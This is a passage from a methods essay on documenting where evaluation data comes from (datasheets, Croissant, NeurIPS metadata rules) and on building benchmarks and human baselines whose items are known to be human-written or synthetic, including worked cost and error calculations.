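
Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to serve as "verification or proof" of a dataset's contents. If a datasheet describes essays as human-written, the reader is relying on the dataset creators' claim.

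Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, also in 2018. These describe the speakers or writers, the annotators, and the time and place of the original speech or writing. Data Cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, summarise a dataset for the teams that might use it, but don't trace the history of individual items.

Croissant is a machine-readable documentation format maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) added 20 "responsible AI" entries, including the collection period and any software used for labelling, but none for synthetic data. Version 1.1 of the main format, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, can record the history of a whole dataset, a file or an individual record. In one example from MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, every image label includes the identifier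 of the annotator who chose it.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote the *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) for businesses that buy and sell data. The standards attach one metadata identifier to each dataset. According to CMSWire, the "generation date" is when someone created the current dataset, so a 2026 compilation of letters from 1950 would carry the date 2026. The standards body OASIS has taken over this work and published a draft for public comment in May 2026 (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

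| Form | Who fills it in | What it describes | Model involvement | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasheet | The dataset's creators | The whole set | Only for values derived from other data | Collection period and age of the material |
| Data statement | The dataset's creators | The whole set | No entry | Time of the original speech or writing |
| Data Card | The team that made the set | The whole set | "Artificially generated" is one possible collection method | Collection period |
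| Croissant 1.1 | Authors, with basic entries from the host | The whole set, a file, a column or a single value | Optional, for any person or program | Optional, at any level |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Suppliers of data | The whole set | "Machine-generated" is one possible production method | Date of the current dataset |

Croissant 1.1 is therefore the only one of the five designed to record each item's origin, and doing so is optional.

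### What NeurIPS and dataset hosts require

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has made part of this documentation compulsory. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) requires every dataset submission to include a Croissant file with a minimum set of responsible-AI entries. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, omitting these entries may be grounds for rejection.

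Authors must describe how they collected and labelled the data, including the collection period and any models used. They must also answer yes or no when asked whether the dataset contains synthetic data. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* calls this answer "the entry point, not the end point" and urges authors to name the generator and its version, but the guidelines only encourage those details.

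The yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing about contamination. A benchmark for testing detectors contains synthetic text by design, so the correct answer is "yes" whether or not all its "human" texts are authentic. With no "unknown" option, a "no" for a collection of supposedly human essays could mean that the makers checked every essay or that they never considered the question.

Software may also miss the answer or get it wrong. NeurIPS files the entry under Croissant's responsible-AI vocabulary, but version 1.0 of that vocabulary has no such term, according to MIT's *RAI Metadata*, the manual for a program that writes Croissant files. MIT's program therefore stores the answer under a different name, so a search for NeurIPS's name would not find it. More seriously, an earlier release treated the word "false" as "true" if an author put it in quotation marks, so the program recorded synthetic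 content when the author had said there was none.

Large dataset hosts such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically, but fill in only basic entries like the name, licence and file structure. So MLCommons's count of 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata doesn't show how many makers have documented their data's origin.

Requirements are stricter for data that is openly synthetic. The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* calls for the date of generation, the sources used and the word "synthetic" in the title. The makers of a contaminated dataset can't follow such a rule because they don't know it contains synthetic data.

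### How completely authors fill in the forms

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets on four hosts. Of these pages, 92% described the items, but only 19% gave the collection period and 8% gave information about the people who collected the data. None listed errors found after release or explained what happened to older versions. The study first appeared in 2023, before the NeurIPS requirement.

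*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, taken from papers that introduce datasets rather than from hosts' web pages. People checked the entries for 102 papers, and a language model alone extracted the entries for another 500.

| Information in the paper | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read by a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the authors collected the data | 100% | 99% |
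| Software used for labelling | 72% | 79% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Plan for updates and versions | 51% | 35% |
| Who the annotators were | 43% | 30% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |

Authors nearly always explain how they collected their data, but only about a quarter say when. This matters because a date is some of the best evidence that a person wrote a text. Both audits checked only whether information was present, not whether it was true. They may also miss details that authors put elsewhere, such as on a web page in the case of Arda and colleagues.

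Dataset hosts could probably improve documentation. Rondina and colleagues found that 92% of Hugging Face pages and all the pages from the University of California, Irvine, linked to papers that used the dataset, but none from Kaggle or OpenML did. They attribute such gaps to whether a host's form has a field for the information. A required field for the collection period might therefore achieve more than another set of recommendations.

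### Why "written by human annotators" is not enough

Suppose a dataset's documentation describes its 1,000 essays as "written by human annotators". Of the annotators, 600 wrote in a supervised room and 400 wrote at home, where 80 of them used a chatbot to produce the whole essay. Even a reader who knew that 8% of the essays were AI-generated could only conclude that any given essay was 92% likely to be authentic. If each item's record included the writing conditions, an audit could find that the rate was 20% for essays written at home and close to zero for the rest. An evaluator could then score systems on the supervised essays alone.

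A general description can also be true of the source material and false of the finished set, as with the misfiled texts in DetectRL.

Arda and colleagues describe the answer labels for the 102 papers in their own benchmark as "human-validated". This is accurate, but it leaves out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 first filled in every answer. At least three people then rated each answer and could correct it. To test whether this process favoured Claude, the researchers repeated it for ten papers with GPT-5.4 supplying the first answers.

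| Model tested | Score when Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the first answers | Score when GPT-5.4 supplied them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |

People had validated both answer keys, but each key strongly favoured the model that had drafted it. Ten papers is a small sample, though the differences are large. Because the researchers knew which model had drafted the answers, they could leave it out of the ranking. They had also recorded whether a person had replaced each answer, so they could rank the other systems on the 376 replaced answers (of 3,060) alone, and the order was nearly the same.

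### A record for one item

The table below is an invented record for item 381, the essay in the earlier custody log. It shows the kind of detail an evaluation maker could keep.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Item and label | 381. "Human-written" in version 1.0, "origin unverified" from version 1.1 |
| Source | Contributor 114, through the collection form |
| Date | Received 3 March, 10:02, by the server's clock. Written the same morning, according to the contributor |
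| Hash | Original 91c04e7a, released text 5fd2b836 |
| Conditions | At home, unsupervised, fixed fee. Instructions banned generative models but allowed a spelling checker |
| Declared model assistance | None |
| Origin evidence | The contributor's declaration. The form's typing record shows that most of the text arrived in one paste |
| Later corrections | 12 June: a random audit requested drafts and the contributor had none. Label changed in version 1.1 |

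The record separates the contributor's claims from observations. The server logged when the essay arrived, but the time of writing is the contributor's claim. Likewise, "declared model assistance: none" means that the contributor denied using a model, and the typing record is separate evidence about whether to believe the denial. If a contributor declares help, the entry should name the model and describe how it was used.

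The new label is "origin unverified" instead of "AI-written" because people also paste essays from their own word processors. Keeping the old label in the record lets anyone who tested a system on version 1.0 check whether the change affects their result.

Croissant 1.1 could store most of this. It can attribute each value to a person or program, and its entries for files include hashes. But if all the essays are in one spreadsheet, that file's hash covers the whole spreadsheet, so each essay needs its own hash in an extra column. The type of origin evidence would also need a column, because the responsible-AI vocabulary has no entry for it.

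Someone who starts documenting a dataset two years after collecting it can still compute hashes, but filling in the form won't replace evidence that nobody kept. If there are no drafts and no record of the writing conditions, the honest entry is "none".

### Entries for the whole set

Some information applies to the whole dataset, most importantly the definition of "synthetic" used to label its items. For example, a dataset's maker might write, "A generative model produced more than half of the words; spelling correction does not count."

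The documentation should also state the estimated contamination rate, with its range and the method used to estimate it. Suppose the makers audit 400 random items from a set of 5,000 and find 12 synthetic ones and 20 whose origin they cannot establish. Between 3% and 8% of the sample is then synthetic. After allowing for sampling error, the documentation should give a range of about 2% to 11%.

A version history lists which items changed, when and why. In this example, version 1.1 might remove the 12 synthetic items and relabel the 20 uncertain ones. The maintainers should also note in the history that these changes barely lower the contamination rate. If the 3% rate confirmed in the audit holds for the 4,600 unaudited items, about 138 synthetic items remain. Anyone who reports a score should name the version, since scores on versions 1.0 and 1.1 are not strictly comparable.

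### Cost, privacy and false declarations

Many authors would rather avoid the work of documentation. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors with accepted papers in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets track reported trouble with submission, mostly with hosting and Croissant files. Even for thousands of items, a collection form can automatically save the time, hash, contributor number and version of the instructions, so people have to enter only the declarations, audit results and corrections.

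Having a language model write the documentation afterwards is a poorer way to save effort. Arda and colleagues tested 24 extraction systems and found them far from reliable on the longer responsible-AI entries. No system could recover a collection date that the dataset's authors never wrote down. Gebru and colleagues also opposed automating datasheets, because they wanted creators to think about the questions before collecting data and change their plans if necessary.

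Detailed records can expose contributors. Drafts and typing records may contain personal information, and Croissant's example attaches each annotator's age and gender to every label. Arda and colleagues published all their individual ratings under pseudonyms, along with each annotator's role, experience and workload. Pseudonyms protect people less well in a small group. Only four of the 22 annotators were faculty members, so a colleague might guess who one of them was. An evaluation maker can publish the pseudonym and the type of evidence, and share the drafts only with auditors. Each contributor should have the same pseudonym across the set, so that auditors can find all of a person's items if that person turns out to have used a chatbot.

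The contributors who most need to declare model use are also the most likely to lie about it. In the Prolific summarising experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with strict signs of model use admitted it. At that rate, declarations would identify about 28 of 80 synthetic essays in a set of 1,000, and removing them would lower the contamination rate from 8% to about 5.3%. Contributors who feared losing their pay would probably admit it less often. However, in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, nine of the 44 researchers who had seen signs of model use said that workers had volunteered the information, which would go unrecorded if the form had no place for it.

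### Keeping the records from becoming an answer key

Public item records could also give the tested systems the answers when a benchmark asks whether an essay is human-written. A model might learn the answers in training, and a system with web access could compute an essay's hash and look it up in the published list. Changing one character of the essay would defeat the hash lookup, but not a search for the text itself.

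This is harder to avoid at NeurIPS, which requires authors to make accepted datasets public, although its metadata editor also lists controlled access as one way to reduce misuse. One compromise is to publish the entries for the whole set and keep the item records private while the test is in use. The makers could timestamp the private records, as with the test set itself, to prove later that they had not altered them. Outsiders could not check individual labels in the meantime, so an independent auditor should have access to the full records.

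## Collecting items so that their labels are known

Evaluators who control how people and machines produce test items know each item's label from the start, so they don't have to mark items "origin unverified." This costs more than collecting finished work.

Telling remote workers not to use a model is not enough to prevent it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 41 of the 44 researchers who had seen signs of model use had expected it, and 31 of them had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks. These figures cover only researchers who saw signs of model use, so they don't show how often precautions work. Velutharambath and colleagues also suspect that a warning against using a model may give some workers the idea of using one.

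### Supervised writing and recorded work

Suppose an evaluator needs 400 essays and must be certain that people wrote them. Writers come in groups of 20, hand over their phones, and use laptops that run only a word processor. They learn the topic only once they sit down, because a writer who knew it earlier could memorise a chatbot's essay. A supervisor watches, and the software records their keystrokes and saves a hash of each finished file.

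If each session lasts two hours and writers earn $25 an hour, their pay comes to $20,000, or $50 an essay, not including the room and staff. The essays will also be less polished than work people do at home over a week, and will come only from people willing to travel.

Recording people at home is cheaper. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a mostly remote study that required participants to record their screens and offered computers at set locations to those without a reliable one. A screen recording shows a chatbot window but not a phone beside the keyboard. For this reason, researchers in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) attended every session and also reviewed participants' videos, but they still had to exclude one person who had used AI against the rules. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological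 laboratory* (2025) likewise argues for direct observation in laboratory studies, for both safety and data.

### Making both items from one brief

A test of detectors needs both synthetic and authentic items, and an evaluator can get both from the same brief, such as "a fruit stall on a wet street at dusk, seen from across the road". A photographer takes the picture with a supplied phone while an assistant watches. The evaluator generates an image from the same words and saves the prompt and the model's version. The origin of both images is then known, and because their subjects match, a detector can't score well just by learning which subjects, such as sunsets, are more common in synthetic images.

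The evaluator should write the brief before either picture exists. If they instead caption an existing photograph and generate an image from the caption, that image may lack the clutter that the caption left out. Both files also need the same resizing, compression and naming. Otherwise, a detector can learn the difference in processing, as Shill and Nandi's experiments showed.

The photographs account for nearly all the cost. An evaluator who keeps them private can reuse them, and can generate new synthetic counterparts from the saved briefs whenever a new image model appears. The main weakness is that an evaluator typically makes each synthetic image with one plain request, whereas a forger may try 50 times, keep the best result and edit it. Some of the synthetic items should therefore come from people paid to fool the detector.

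### Answers that need no trust in the author

Some labels are reliable no matter who wrote the answer, because they come from a check the author doesn't control, such as a set of tests for code. *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, required solutions to pass an acceptance test suite. Such tests are easy to rerun but miss whatever they don't cover, as the audit of SWE-Bench showed. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

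Physical measurement costs much more. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, instruments supplied most of the results. For example, an automated counter measured how many cells were alive, and a sequencing company read the DNA that participants had assembled. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so the assessors couldn't tell which participants had access to AI. People still chose the pass marks, and the researchers lowered one to a fifth of its original value after the trial but before learning who was in which group.

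Later events can also supply the correct answer. In a companion study to the same trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with language models would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A forecaster who secretly asked a chatbot couldn't have corrupted this answer key, because the answer didn't exist yet. However, the evaluator has to define the event precisely beforehand and then wait for the outcome.

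Many labels cannot be checked independently. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers, with and without AI agents. The researchers had no verified results apart from those in the papers, so they could measure time saved but not correctness. There is also no instrument for measuring whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous.

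An external check also verifies only the answer. If a control participant secretly gets working code from a chatbot, the code passes its tests and is correctly labeled as working, but the human baseline is wrong because it counts the chatbot's work as human.

### Questioning the author

When supervision is impractical, an evaluator can interview contributors about their work. Schnell explains the advantage using Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator sends written questions to an unseen respondent to try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The interrogator can base each question on the previous answer, while a detector has only a finished text.

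Let π be a questioning strategy, a rule for choosing the next question from the conversation so far. Each strategy produces one distribution of transcripts for human respondents, P_H^π, and another for machines, P_A^π. If human and machine respondents are equally common, the limit for a finished text still applies, so the smallest average error is (1 − TV(P_H^π, P_A^π)) / 2. However, the interrogator can look for the strategy that makes TV largest. A fixed list of questions is itself a strategy, so the best adaptive strategy is at least as good as the best list.

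An interviewer might ask what a writer cut from the first draft, then why that passage didn't fit. The second question is hard to prepare for because it depends on the first answer. Suppose authors answer such questions convincingly 90% of the time, people who submitted a chatbot's essay do so 50% of the time, and the answers are independent. The lowest possible average error is then 30% with one question and about 13% with five.

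Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 essays, 80 of them synthetic, interviews each contributor, and keeps the essays whose contributors give at least four convincing answers out of five. This removes about 65 synthetic essays and 75 authentic ones, and contamination falls from 8% to about 1.7%. At 15 minutes each, the interviews take 250 hours.

Interviews test whether contributors understand their text, which is only indirect evidence that they wrote it. Someone who has studied a chatbot's essay may explain it well. Schnell notes that an honest author may do badly because of time pressure, poor verbal fluency or an unfamiliar format. The interviews should take place in person, because a contributor on a video call could read out a chatbot's answers.

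### Keeping a comparison group free of AI

Safety studies often compare people who have AI with people who don't, and it is hard to keep the second group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers and that control participants may use chatbots "after hours".

In the laboratory trial, the firewalls also blocked AI search summaries. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and software recorded which websites and applications people used on the study's devices. Participants agreed not to study the tasks outside their 39 four-hour sessions. In the exit survey, four of the 76 control participants said they had used AI for help, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding these four participants changed none of the conclusions.

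Other participants may have kept quiet, but it is possible to calculate how much that would matter. If a share k of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, then

measured effect = (1 − k) × true effect

If four of the 76 people assigned to work without language models secretly used them, the measured effect would shrink by about 5%, and if 15 did, by about 20%. Secret use on that scale couldn't hide a large benefit. A bigger problem is that only four of 77 people with language models and five of 76 without them finished. The 95% range for the ratio between the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out that the models more than doubled the completion rate.

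This much control is expensive. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a post by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That is about $12,400 per participant. METR compares the total with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than finding money.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) took lighter precautions. They told control participants not to use language models and to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Their platform logged every call to its own models, but they acknowledge they can't rule out use elsewhere. They point out that most participants on the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat.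 Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. Cheating by the control group would probably have reduced that ratio, so light precautions are less worrying here than in a study that finds no effect.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. The interviewees suggested using restricted laptops, blocking sites, scheduling the groups at different times, and offering an "amnesty" after the study, which takes almost no effort and lets participants admit using AI without penalty.

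#### What to do with people who broke the rule

One way to handle participants who break the rules on AI use is to keep them in their assigned group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* did this with the roughly 13% of control participants who may have used AI. This preserves the random assignment but understates the effect of AI. Suppose people score 20% unaided and 50% with AI. If 13% of the control group secretly uses AI with full benefit, the group scores about 24%, and the measured gain falls from 30 points to 26.

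Excluding violators, as *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* did, causes a different error if the weakest participants are the most likely to cheat. If the 13% would have scored 5% unaided, the remaining participants average about 22%, which is still above the true baseline of 20%. *Echoes of AI* reclassified a participant who admitted using AI, which has the same drawback. The safest approach is to report the result with and without the violators, as the laboratory trial did.

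Mistakes matter more in small studies. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of programmers changing unfamiliar code, kept a participant who had twice opened AI search summaries by accident. Each group had only five people, so that participant was a fifth of their group. *More than a Judge* (2026) found from questionnaires that use of outside AI tools was common, though usually partial. It treated this use as a "real but bounded confound", although the bound depends on participants' own accounts.

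Pilot runs can reveal secret AI use in time to fix the problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how developers learn a new programming library with and without AI. The blogger smbadiwe reports that the researchers found control participants secretly using AI in the pilot studies.

### When people refuse to work without AI

Some people now won't join a group that has to work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) warned that heavy users of AI might decline to take part, and one developer in the study said they were unlikely to take part again.

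METR (2026) reported that this problem was much larger in a follow-up that began in August 2025. The 57 developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. More developers than before declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

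Developers who had also taken part in the first study were 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also ban AI entirely for some developers and allow it for others. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them would refuse to take part.

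Other studies have accommodated participants' existing habits. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* put participants who had rarely or never used AI for programming into its groups without AI, and *Echoes of AI* let people keep their preferred way of working. This reduces the temptation to cheat, but the groups then differ before the experiment starts. A human baseline built this way shows what people who avoid AI can do, and should be labeled accordingly.

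### A plan for a 2,000-item test

Suppose a news organisation wants to test a detector on photographs that the public sends in. The evaluator could build a set of 2,000 images from four groups.

| Group | Images | How the evaluator knows the origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned photographs | 700 | An assistant watches each one being taken on a supplied phone |
| Images generated from the same briefs | 700 | The evaluator generates them with several models and saves the prompts |
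| Disguised synthetic images | 200 | Hired forgers record how they made each one |
| Random submissions from the public | 400 | Unknown at first |

The commissioned photographs need the most control because false alarms are rare and therefore hard to measure. If the detector flags none of the 700, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. Seventy photographers with ten briefs each would provide more variety than seven with 100 each. If ten photographs take half a day, the assistants need 35 working days. The documentation should also specify whether a picture that the phone automatically enhanced counts as a "real photograph".

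The 400 submissions are included for realism and start with the label "origin unverified". Staff then ask the senders for the original files and other pictures taken at the same time. Some senders won't reply, and those with authentic photographs are probably more willing to help, so the images that staff can trace can't serve as a trusted subset.

The evaluator should report each group separately. Here are some invented results.

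| Group | Images | Flagged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned photographs | 700 | 7 | 1% false alarms |
| Images generated from the same briefs | 700 | 665 | 95% sensitivity |
| Disguised synthetic images | 200 | 120 | 60% sensitivity |
| Submissions traced to a camera | 250 | 10 | 4% false alarms |
| Submissions traced to a generator | 10 | 8 | Too few for a useful estimate |
| Submissions that staff couldn't trace | 140 | 22 | No error rate |

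Across the 1,860 images of known origin, the detector is right 93% of the time. That figure means little because it depends on the mix of images the evaluator chose. With 700 disguised images and 200 plain ones, the same detector would be right 83% of the time. The share of synthetic images among the submissions is also very uncertain, ranging from 2.5% if all the untraced images are authentic to 37.5% if they are all synthetic.

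The plan gives up a good deal of deployment's realism in exchange for control over the items. The commissioned photographs include no breaking news or shaky pictures from frightened bystanders, and the hired forgers have different motives from real ones. Paskov and colleagues describe the same trade-off in studies of people, where tight control makes cause and effect clearer but the setting less like ordinary use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study specify the people, tasks and settings to which its findings apply.

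Suppose that 2% of 10,000 incoming photographs are synthetic and half of those are disguised. The detector would catch about 155 of the 200 synthetic photographs. If it also flagged 1% of the real photographs, as in the controlled result, 61% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged 4% of them, only 28% would be correct, so an editor who had seen only the controlled result would trust the detector too much.

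Using only submissions from the public wouldn't solve this, because the evaluator couldn't calculate an error rate without the tracing. Instead, the evaluator can make the controlled items more realistic after establishing their origin. If many of the falsely flagged submissions came through a messaging app, the evaluator can send the 700 commissioned photographs through the same app and test them again without making their labels less reliable. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4%, the app's compression is the likely cause.
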